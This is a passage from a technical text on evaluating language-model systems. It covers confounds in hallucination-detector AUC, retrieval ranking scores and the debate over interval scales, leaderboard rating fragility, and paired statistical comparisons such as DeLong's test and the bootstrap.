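The results can differ because length sometimes does help predict whether an answer is correct. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, the incorrect ones were on average more than twice as long as the correct ones. When they asked for long answers, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%, but correct and incorrect answers had almost the same average length. A detector that used only length would do little better than chance on those long answers, so its AUC depends on the prompt as well as the model.

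A detector's score can also reflect answer length when it seems to measure something else. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's answers to mathematics problems. The count had an AUC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a correction for length.

#### Comparing answers of similar length

A team can check for this by calculating AUC among answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four equal groups by length. Its detector had an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980 within each group, so differences in length between the groups cannot explain its performance.

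Another approach is to balance the test set by length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched the lengths of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers across four models and two datasets. A detector that used only length then had an AUC of 0.500 to 0.530, so other detectors could gain little from length.

Matching answers by length can remove a real signal along with the false one. If long answers do contain more errors, length can help a team choose which answers to check. Testing whether a detector can identify missing support still requires comparing answers of equal length.

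### Pooling groups with different error rates

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Within each fifth, length had an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57, so most of its predictive value came from differences between the fifths.

The same can happen with topics, models or any other groups that differ in error rate, because a pooled AUC also compares outputs from different groups. Suppose a model gives ungrounded answers to 10 of 100 easy questions and 50 of 100 hard ones. A detector scores every answer to a hard question 1 and every answer to an easy question 0, regardless of the answer's content.

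| Ungrounded answer from | Grounded answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | Easy questions | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Hard questions | Hard questions | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 (ties) |
| Easy questions | Easy questions | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 (ties) |
| Easy questions | Hard questions | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 6,200/8,400 = 0.74, although the AUC within each group is 0.50. This detector would help a team decide which topic to review first, but it couldn't pick out a bad answer within either topic.

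Pooling can also make a good detector look worse. Suppose a detector perfectly ranks the answers within each of two models, but scores every answer from the second model higher than any from the first. If both models write the same number of answers and half of each model's answers are ungrounded, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the detector misranks every pair of an ungrounded answer from the first model and a grounded one from the second.

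*HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that describe chest X-rays. Answer length alone had a pooled AUC of 0.782, but its AUC was 0.449 on one type of question, where all the answers were short.

#### A constant guess that scored 0.715

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found an extreme case when they tried to predict how difficult a task would be for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks using tools) before running any agent on it. Their data covered 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks.

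They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Earlier work had judged difficulty predictions by using this difference as a score for each attempt, then calculating how often a successful attempt scored higher than an unsuccessful one:

AUC = P(ability of successful agent − predicted difficulty of its task > ability of unsuccessful agent − predicted difficulty of its task)

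If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the difficulty term cancels. The AUC is then the chance that a randomly chosen success came from a more able agent than a randomly chosen failure, so it does not measure anything about the tasks.

| Predicted difficulty | AUC | Pairs of tasks ordered correctly within a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty estimated from the actual results | 0.937 | 100% |
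| Average difficulty of the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Real difficulties, randomly shuffled | 0.610 | 50% |

The two middle rows give every task in a benchmark the same value, and ties count as failures here, so they order no pairs within a benchmark. A new predictor could therefore raise the AUC from 0.715 to 0.806 just by identifying which benchmark a task came from.

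Krsteski and Meyer instead standardised difficulty within each benchmark and measured rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for identical orderings. Their best predictor reached 0.399 when its training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on new benchmarks. Its predictions contain some information about difficulty, but much less than an AUC near 0.8 would suggest.

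A team testing detectors can similarly calculate an AUC within each group and average the results, but it has to decide whether larger groups should count for more. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports both pooled results and results that give each of five subject areas equal weight.

### A benchmark with retrieved documents

Public tests of detectors differ in where their errors come from. In HaluEval, researchers told a language model to write wrong answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, argue that such errors are easier to recognise than those a model makes on its own. They released a benchmark, TRIVIA+, containing 3,224 answers that three models gave based on reference documents. People labelled 1,123 of them (35%) as ungrounded.

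TRIVIA+ also has much longer documents than earlier tests of this kind, averaging 9,300 characters compared with 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as ungrounded if any sentence in it was unsupported. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
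|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral model fine-tuned on labelled answers | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.729 |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on errors written on request but much weaker on natural ones. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question, was close to chance on RAGTruth but had the highest AUC on TRIVIA+. The judge outputs only yes or no, which may lower its AUC.

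Small test sets make such rankings even less stable. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on two small models. A simple word-overlap score ranked first on one model and third on the other. But the models answered few questions correctly, so each AUC used only 5 to 12 correct answers, and the 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide.

Chen and colleagues also report that all detectors do worse with long documents. They measure this with F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 with documents under 1,000 characters to 0.621 with those over 5,000. But ungrounded answers made up 40% of the first group and 28% of the second, and precision falls when the base rate does. If the judge's true and false positive rates had stayed at their overall values, its F1 would still have fallen from about 0.73 to 0.64. The fine-tuned detector's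 F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504, more than the change in base rate alone would cause.

Santilli and colleagues also tested labels supplied by a language model. A judge that had seen a few examples agreed with the human labels on 73.8% of answers, but with another language-model judge on 93.0%. The two judges probably make many of the same mistakes, and those count as correct when one is marked against the other. The researchers recommend language-model judges for labelling but warn against using the same model as both the judge and part of the detector.

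TRIVIA+ draws its questions from five sources. The share of ungrounded answers ranges from 14.4% for questions about COVID-19 to 50.0% for a set that requires reasoning over paragraphs. Scoring each answer only by its source's share of ungrounded answers gives an AUC of about 0.66. The detectors' AUCs of 0.729 to 0.795 are calculated on all five sources together, so a developer who fine-tunes a detector on this benchmark should also calculate its AUC within each source.

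## Scores for ranked search results and pairwise ratings

In the running case, a search step often chooses the documents that the model reads. This component, the *retriever*, returns a ranked list, and people mark each document on it as relevant to the question or not. A team that changes its retriever usually reports a *ranking score*, which turns the order of the list into a number between 0 and 1. Three are common:

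- *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, or 0 if the list has none.
- *Average precision* goes down the list to each relevant document in turn, takes the share of documents so far that are relevant, and averages these shares. Relevant documents that the retriever missed count as 0.
- *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives each document credit for its relevance and divides that credit by log₂(1 + position). It then adds up the results and divides the total by the total for the best possible order.

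Suppose the relevant documents in a list of five are in positions 1 and 4. The reciprocal rank is 1. The average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The nDCG is (1 + 0.431)/(1 + 0.631) = 0.877, where the denominator is the score for the best order, with the relevant documents in positions 1 and 2.

Moffat calculates these scores for all ten ways of placing two relevant documents among five, including these four:

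| Positions of the relevant documents | Reciprocal rank | Average precision | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.877 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.693 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.501 |

The last row shows the worst possible order, which still has an nDCG of 0.501. Random orders of the five documents average 0.72. A retriever that rises from 0.50 to 0.75 on such lists has therefore gone from the worst possible order to slightly better than chance, so calling it "50% better" would be misleading.

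The formula for nDCG also varies. The original version, with base-2 logarithms, does not discount the first two positions and divides by log₂(position) after that. It would give the list in the second row 0.75 instead of 0.877. If people grade relevance on several levels, the evaluator also has to decide how much credit each grade gets. Moffat's example uses 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 for four grades, but another evaluator could choose different numbers that keep the grades in the same order.

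### The uneven steps of reciprocal rank

Teams usually average these scores over many questions. For example, retriever A might put the first relevant document in position 1 for one question and position 10 for another, while retriever B puts it in position 2 for both.

| | First relevant documents | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 2 |

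A has the better average reciprocal rank and B has the better average position, even though both scores rank the lists in the same order for any single question. This happens because the effect of a change in position on reciprocal rank depends on where the document starts. Moving the document from position 2 to position 1 adds 0.50 to the reciprocal rank, while moving it from 10 to 2 adds only 0.40.

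The staircase formula for average grades also works here. If S₁ is the share of questions with a relevant document in first place, S₂ the share with one in the top two, and so on, then

mean reciprocal rank = (1/2)S₁ + (1/6)S₂ + (1/12)S₃ + (1/20)S₄ + …

The first position gets half the weight. A has the higher S₁ (50% versus 0%), but B has the higher S₂ through S₉ (100% versus 50%), so which one scores higher overall depends on how we weight the positions.

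The right weights depend on how the model uses the documents. If it reads the top five and uses them equally well in any order, only S₅ matters. In that case, the team should prefer B despite its lower mean reciprocal rank, because B supplies a relevant document for both questions and A for only one.

### The case against averaging

Norbert Fuhr, a researcher in information retrieval (the study of search systems), objected to reciprocal rank in 2017. The score falls by 0.5 when the first relevant result moves from position 1 to position 2, and by the same amount when it moves from position 2 to not being found. He concluded that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale and put its use first in a list of ten common mistakes.

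Fuhr then extended the argument with Marco Ferrante and Nicola Ferro. They start from two changes that improve any list: replacing an irrelevant document with a relevant one, and moving a relevant document up past an irrelevant one. If such changes turn one list into another, all the usual scores agree on the order of the two lists. Otherwise the scores can disagree. For example, suppose four relevant documents exist and a retriever returns four results. A list with one relevant document, in first place, has a reciprocal rank of 1 and an average precision of 0.25. A list with relevant documents in positions 2, 3 and 4 has a reciprocal rank of 0.5 and an average precision of 0.48.

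If the scores disagreed about order, that would only mean that they measure different things. The main objection is that the possible values of most scores are unevenly spaced. On this view, such scores are not interval scales, and claims about their averages are unsafe. For example, the gain in average precision from moving a relevant document from fourth place to third depends on how many relevant documents are ranked above it. In the same setting, the gain is 0.021 if there are none, 0.042 if there is one and 0.063 if there are two.

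A few scores have evenly spaced possible values for a single question and a fixed list length. One is *precision*, here the share of listed documents that are relevant. Another is a version of *rank-biased precision* that gives a relevant document 1/2 in first place, 1/4 in second, 1/8 in third and so on.

Questions with different numbers of relevant documents cause a separate problem. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the retriever finds. Suppose question 1 has one relevant document and question 2 has ten, and each retriever returns ten results.

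| | Found for question 1 | Found for question 2 | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 of 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

By both precision and recall, C did better on question 1 and D did better on question 2. But averaging precision over the two questions ranks C and D differently from averaging recall, because finding one relevant document raises recall by 1 on question 1 and by only 0.1 on question 2. Ferrante and colleagues compare this to averaging the weights of objects on planets with different gravity.

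### Replacing scores with equally spaced ranks

Their remedy keeps the order that a score gives to the possible lists and makes the steps equal:

1. Write down every possible list of a given length. With two labels and ten positions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
2. Calculate the score of each list.
3. Sort the distinct values from lowest to highest and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. Use these numbers in place of the original scores.

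For reciprocal rank, this means averaging positions, counting a failed search as one position below the end of the list. The new score gives equal weight to every share from S₁ down to the cut-off.

The cut-off affects the result when a miss counts as one position past the end of the list. Suppose one retriever puts the relevant document first for one question and misses it for another, while a second retriever puts it fourth both times. With lists of five, the mean positions are 3.5 and 4, so the first retriever does better. With lists of ten, they are 6 and 4, so the second does better. Ferrante and colleagues warn against mixing lists of different lengths for a related reason, since each length has its own scale.

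They tested the remedy on results that research groups had submitted to TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Each of the three collections has 50 questions, which TREC calls topics.

| Collection | Documents | Systems | Pairs of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 8 | 528,155 | 129 | 8,256 |
| New York Times articles | 1,855,658 | 75 | 2,775 |
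| Washington Post articles | 595,037 | 72 | 2,556 |

They cut the lists at 5, 10, 20 and 30 results and compared the order of the systems before and after the remedy. With reciprocal rank, about 3% to 16% of pairs of systems changed places, with higher percentages for longer lists. With precision and the evenly spaced rank-biased precision, no pairs changed places, as expected.

They also ran eight statistical tests at the 5% level to see which pairs of systems differed significantly. Some compare two systems at a time, such as the t test, and others compare all the systems at once, such as analysis of variance. On average, they report, the remedy changed 25% of the decisions, give or take 11 points. This percentage divides the number of changed pairs by the number of pairs that were significant before the remedy, so it can exceed 100%. These examples use lists of 30:

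| Score, test and collection | Significant before | Lost | Gained | Change as reported | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank, t test, TREC 8 | 4,582 | 903 | 454 | 30% | 16% |
| Reciprocal rank, one-way analysis of variance, New York Times | 285 | 203 | 2 | 72% | 7% |
| Recall, one-way analysis of variance, New York Times | 69 | 0 | 385 | 558% | 14% |
| nDCG, t test, Washington Post | 1,883 | 163 | 21 | 10% | 7% |

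The average also depends heavily on a few extreme cases. A plain average of all 264 published percentages for lists of 30 is about 15%, and four entries for recall and average precision account for more than two fifths of it. It would therefore be a misreading to say that a quarter of all comparisons came out differently.

The experiment shows that many conclusions depend on the spacing of the scores. A changed decision may not be a corrected mistake, because nobody knows which of these systems truly differ. Two of the eight tests, the sign test and the Friedman test, never changed their results because they use only the order of the systems on each question, which the remedy preserves.

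### Moffat's reply

Moffat argues that the uneven steps are intentional. A ranked list is a category, like a professor's rank, and has no number of its own. A score assigns each category a number for how useful the list is to someone. If facts outside the score justify those numbers, we can average them as a university can average its professors' salaries.

His main example is an imaginary search company whose market research finds that users would pay 1 cent for a list whose first relevant document is in first place, 0.50 cents if it is in second place, 0.33 cents for third and 0.25 cents for fourth. In a sample of ten searches, the first relevant document is in first place five times, second place once, third place three times and fourth place once. The company would earn 5.00 + 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 6.75 cents, or 0.675 cents per search. The mean reciprocal rank is also 0.675, so it correctly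 predicts the company's income per search.

On this view, Fuhr's objection overlooks the possibility that users mind a relevant result dropping from first to second place as much as they mind it dropping from second place out of the results entirely. Objections to the size of a score's steps should be based on what users find useful.

Moffat also denies that an interval scale needs evenly spaced values. A given difference only has to mean the same thing wherever it occurs on the scale. The first days of the months, for example, are unevenly spaced, but we can still measure the time between them in seconds.

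He thinks the remedy would make good scores worse. Applied to reciprocal rank, it treats a drop from position 99 to position 100 as equal to a drop from first to second, which few users would accept. Researchers have known since the 1960s that they could report the position instead, and he takes their reluctance as a sign that position represents usefulness badly. The approved version of rank-biased precision doesn't always have even steps either. If only one relevant document exists, the score is 0.5 in first place, 0.25 in second and 0 if the retriever misses it. The drop from first to second therefore equals the drop from second to missing, the same pattern that Fuhr criticised in reciprocal rank.

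This defence holds only if the evaluator chooses the score before seeing the results and can justify its values. Averages of two different scores are not comparable, because the scores rest on different assumptions about users. Even if a score can be averaged, some significance tests may not suit it.

### The response, and what each side establishes

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) answered in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*. They make three main points:

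- Equal spacing is one of the axioms from which measurement theorists construct an interval scale. If one difference is larger than another, the theory requires an object that marks off the smaller difference inside the larger one.
- Having a good reason for choosing some numbers doesn't make claims about them meaningful in the technical sense.
- The remedy preserves each score's order of the lists. They never claimed that it measures usefulness better.

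They also reject the argument about a single relevant document. They say a scale should serve all questions, just as the same ruler measures both short and tall trees.

*An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (Giner, 2023) traces the dispute to different theories of measurement. Ferrante and colleagues work within the representational view, and Giner sees similarities between Moffat's position and the operational view.

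The axiom matters if the ranked lists are the only source of the scale. Nobody could construct the kilogram just by comparing weights of 1, 2 and 10 kilograms with one another, but someone who already has a kilogram scale can weigh all three and average the results. The imaginary search company already has a scale because its prices are in cents. Ferrante and colleagues maintain that these prices do not form an interval scale, but converting them to another currency could not change which retriever earns more.

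Most teams haven't established how much a relevant result is worth at each rank. They use reciprocal rank because other papers do, and Moffat's defence doesn't cover them until they can justify the sizes of its steps. Making the steps equal doesn't solve the problem, because the order of the lists doesn't determine how far apart they should be, and equal spacing is only one choice among many. In the evenly spaced version of rank-biased precision for lists of four documents, one step separates a list with no relevant documents from a list with one in fourth place. One step also separates a list with relevant documents in positions 2, 3 and 4 from a list with a relevant document only in first place. Those two steps are unlikely to matter equally to someone who needs a source.

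#### Evidence that would settle the matter

Some studies already ask people to judge whole lists. Moffat cites a 2019 experiment by Sakai and Zeng, who showed people two results pages side by side, asked which was more relevant overall, and checked how often various scores matched their answers. This tests whether a score puts the lists in the right order, but it gives only weak evidence about whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

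To test whether differences in a ranking score match differences in usefulness, researchers could ask users to choose between a service that puts the answer first half the time and tenth the other half, and one that always puts it second. They could also measure what people pay, or how long they take to finish a task. The findings may differ between groups, since a lawyer looking for every relevant case wants something different from a person looking for a phone number.

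A team whose retriever feeds a language model can measure directly how much a document's position matters. It can place the same relevant document in different positions, run the model and count the grounded answers that address the question. Suppose the share of such answers is 90% with the document in first place, 88% in second and 30% in tenth, where the model never sees it. Retriever A would then average 60% and retriever B 88%. Because these shares count answers, the team can average them without assuming how much more one position is worth than another.

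### Ratings from pairwise votes

Other rankings start from direct comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt from different models and votes for the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns many such votes into one number per model. It gives each model a positive strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The odds that A wins are therefore s(A)/s(B). Strengths can differ by large factors, so leaderboards usually report a *rating* equal to 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. Substituting this into the formula gives

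chance that A beats B = 1 / [1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)]

This formula uses only the difference between the ratings. A 100-point lead gives odds of 10^(100/400) = 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 1,500 and 1,400.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
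| 400 | 90.9% |

The *Elo system*, which comes from chess, uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − its expected win rate) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a constant such as 32. With that K, a model with a 64% chance of winning gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once.

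Adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary and ratios of ratings have no meaning. For example, a model rated 1,400 is not "40% better" than one rated 1,000, because adding 1,000 to both ratings would shrink that advantage to 20%. The lead would still be 400 points, and the odds would still be 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model.

Rating differences correspond to win rates only if the model fits the votes. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the model rates A 200 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. A team can compare that prediction with the actual votes. If A beats C only 60% of the time, or if C usually beats A, no set of ratings can match all three results.

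Even when the rating model fits, equal rating gains multiply the odds of winning a vote by the same factor but don't add the same number of votes. A model that rises from level with a rival to 100 points ahead wins 14 more votes in every hundred against it, while a rise from 300 to 400 points ahead wins only six more. If training raises a model's rating by 100 points, voters would choose the new version over the old one in 64% of contests, but they may be voting for its tone or layout rather than for fewer ungrounded claims.

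### Positions that depend on the other entrants

A leaderboard position carries less information than a rating. A five-point gain could move a model up four places or none, depending on which other models are on the leaderboard.

When systems are ranked by their average position over several tests, adding new systems can reverse the order of two existing ones, even though neither has changed. This can happen to systems A and B, for example, if they take three tests and C and D then join the comparison.

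| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 79 | 79 | 90 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 | | 3.00 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 75 | | 3.33 |

A leads when only A and B compete. Adding C and D drops A from second place to fourth on the third test, and B takes the overall lead. A developer could exploit this by entering extra systems that beat a rival on its weakest test. The equally spaced ranks in the retrieval dispute do not have this weakness, because they come from ordering all possible lists, regardless of which systems are entered.

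If the Bradley–Terry model fits, replacing one entrant should not change the others' ratings relative to each other, except by chance. If it doesn't fit, even their order can change. Suppose A and B each win half of their contests with each other, but A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C only 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, A gets a higher rating than B. If D replaces C, and A beats D 60% of the time while B beats D 90% of the time, B gets a higher rating than A.

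### How stable public leaderboards are

Chatbot Arena, a public site that collects such votes from visitors, uses Bradley–Terry ratings to rank language models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing as few as two of the 57,477 votes in an arena of this kind would change the top-ranked model.

| Games left out beforehand | Votes to drop before the leader changes |
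|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Those of the second-placed model | 38 |
| Those of the models in places 2 to 5 | 63 |

These votes were carefully chosen, so losing any two at random would not usually have this effect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* offers near-ties between the top models as one explanation, which would make the result less surprising. A model with a one-point lead has an expected win rate of 50.1%, and distinguishing that from an even contest with the usual 95% margin of error would take about 460,000 direct votes between the two models. A lead of 10 points would take about 4,600 votes, and a lead of 100 points about 50. But close ties at the top don't fully explain the result, since 63 votes are still only about 0.1% of the total. Expert voters and harder prompts might separate the models more clearly.

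*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found similar fragility in seven sets of pairwise comparisons. Changing fewer than 1% of the comparisons substantially affected which models were at the top and the overall order. Removing certain influential models could also reorder many of the others, so when a company retires an old model, the remaining models may change rank even if they are the same as before.

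*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* also cites work on fake votes, careless voters and selective reporting. Selective reporting can inflate a rating even when every vote is honest. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the best result. The published rating will be about 15 points too high on average. That corresponds to a win rate of only 52% against an equal model, but it could move the model up several places where ratings are close together.

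## Designing and wording a comparison of interventions

Suppose a team has trained its model to stay closer to its documents and must decide whether to release the new version. The team can design the comparison in five steps.

1. Name the quantity the decision depends on, such as ungrounded answers per 1,000, hours of review or cost. For a detector, this will usually be the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, or net benefit.
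2. Measure that quantity directly if people can label enough answers.
3. Hold the prompts, the labelling rule and the detector fixed, so that only the intervention changes. If the detector is the intervention, hold the outputs fixed instead.
4. Compare the two versions prompt by prompt.
5. Add AUC or a ranking score last, for questions that the direct measure leaves open, such as how well the detector ranks answers at thresholds the team may use later.

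A team comparing interventions has to decide how to calculate AUC before it sees the results. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares detectors on data divided into five parts. On long answers, a detector called Gated Hybrid came first when the five AUCs were averaged, with 0.731. When all the predictions were pooled into a single AUC, it scored 0.688 and another detector led with 0.728. Both methods are defensible, so a team that chooses between them after seeing both results is also choosing which detector wins.

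The threshold is another such choice. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) chose one threshold on its baseline model and applied it unchanged to every other model. This comparison shows what would happen if a hospital swapped models without changing the threshold. A team that would reset the threshold should compare the models at the same false positive rate.

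A team can also test the comparison method itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where any difference must be noise, and includes changes that the method should detect. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference.

### A paired count

The team runs both versions on the same 1,000 prompts, and people label the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

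| | New version grounded | New version ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Old version grounded | 880 | 20 |
| Old version ungrounded | 50 | 50 |

The number of ungrounded answers falls from 100 to 70. The training repaired 50 answers and spoiled 20, so the difference is 30 per 1,000. Only the 70 prompts whose label changed contribute to it, and its standard error is

√(70 − 30²/1,000) = 8.3 answers per 1,000

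The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 8.3, or about 14 to 46 fewer ungrounded answers per 1,000. If each one takes a staff member 20 minutes to correct, the training saves about 10 hours per 1,000 answers, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15 hours.

If the team had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval would have been 6 to 54. Pairing the answers by prompt makes it a third narrower without more data, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the differences between pairs of models with their own standard errors, as well as each model's score.

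Averaging over several answers to each problem can narrow the interval further. For a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates the standard error of a paired difference at about 4 percentage points without this averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

Intervals can also be too narrow. If the 1,000 prompts were 200 questions, each worded five ways, the answers to the same question would tend to succeed or fail together, and the team should treat each question as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this, and cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error of 8.3 above were 50% too small, the correct interval would run from −3 to 63, and the team could not rule out that the training had no effect.

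### The uncertainty of a difference in AUC

Two AUCs calculated on the same outputs have correlated errors for the same reason. If the sample happens to contain several subtle ungrounded answers, both detectors will look worse than they are, and much of that bad luck cancels when we subtract one AUC from the other. In symbols,

variance of the difference = variance of AUC₁ + variance of AUC₂ − 2 × covariance

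#### DeLong's method

The usual method for estimating these quantities is the one Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. It calculates the share of each output's pairs that are correctly ordered. For an ungrounded output, this is the share of grounded outputs that score below it, and for a grounded output, the share of ungrounded outputs that score above it.

In the earlier example with nine answers, suppose a new detector raises the score of the lowest-scoring ungrounded answer from 0.3 to 0.55 and leaves the other eight scores unchanged. The AUC then rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

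| Answer (old score) | Old share | New share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ungrounded, 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ungrounded, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Ungrounded, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Grounded, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grounded, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Grounded, 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Grounded, 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Grounded, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

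The average change is 0.10 in each class, which equals the difference in AUC. The sample variance of the changes is 0.040 among the four ungrounded answers and 0.01875 among the five grounded ones. Dividing each variance by its class size and adding the results gives 0.040/4 + 0.01875/5 = 0.01375. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.117, so the 95% interval for the difference is 0.10 ± 0.23, or −0.13 to 0.33. Treating the two AUCs as independent would have given a standard error of 0.205.

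Nine answers are far too few for this interval to be reliable. In *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) simulated tests of a single AUC whose true value was about 0.92. DeLong's 95% interval contained the true value only 79% of the time with 20 cases, and 94% of the time with 200.

#### The paired bootstrap

A *paired bootstrap* replaces the formula with repeated resampling:

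1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep both versions' results for each prompt drawn, and calculate both AUCs and their difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling whole prompts also works when the model is the intervention. DeLong's paired method needs the same labelled outputs for both AUCs, but two models give different answers to the same prompt, and one answer may be grounded while the other isn't. Resampling by prompt keeps the two models' answers to each prompt together, so the comparison is still paired.

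*The First Token Knows* (2026) used 1,000 resamples to compare a detector based on an answer's first token with three others, on six combinations of dataset and model. The detector's advantage over the weakest of the three was significant in all six combinations, but its advantage over the other two was significant in only four and three, respectively.

Separate intervals for each detector are not a substitute for an interval on the paired difference between them. *OpenHalDet* gives separate intervals and warns that they are not tests of one detector against another. Two intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above zero, because neither accounts for the errors that the detectors share.

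#### What the interval leaves out

DeLong's method assumes that both detectors were finished before the test and that no test data was used to train them, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains. Researchers often break this assumption by using cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set while the rest is used for training. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared pairs of models that were equally good by design. A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. DeLong's test found a difference in 21% of them after one round of cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds, because each round reuses the same data as if it were new. Of the 210 biomedical studies they reviewed, 97% used a test that ignored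 the dependence created by reusing data.

The interval also applies only to the particular detectors that were trained. In one simulation, Kampf and colleagues trained a model with 100 predictors on 800 cases and tested it on 200. DeLong's 95% interval contained the fitted model's AUC 95% of the time, but only 68% of the time did it contain the AUC that the same type of model would reach with perfectly estimated coefficients. To claim that a training method produces better detectors, and not just that one detector is better than another, a team should train each version several times.

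#### Significant does not mean large

A significant result means that the data would be surprising if there were no difference. In *Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index*, a study of 160 heart patients, a combined score had an AUC of 0.915 for detecting a narrowed artery, and its best single component had 0.902. DeLong's test gave p = 0.020. The test statistic of 2.32 implies a standard error of about 0.0056 and a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.002 to 0.024. That interval corresponds to the combined score ordering between 2 and 24 more pairs of patients correctly in every thousand. The study rightly reports that the advantage is small as well as significant.

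Larger samples make smaller differences statistically significant. If the standard error of a difference is 0.02 with 1,000 outputs, a true difference of 0.002 will usually be significant with a million.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two detectors are equally good. *Does the Ranking Hold?* predicted that a simple word-overlap detector would fall within the confidence interval of a more elaborate one on at least half of its models, and it did. But the intervals were so wide that even a much worse detector could have passed. To claim that two detectors are equivalent, a team should decide beforehand the largest difference it would treat as negligible, such as 0.02, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

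### Checking the claim on other scales

An interval allows for sampling error but not for the choice of scale. If a claim compares the sizes of two improvements, the team should repeat the comparison on at least three scales:

- *Raw*: the AUC or share itself.
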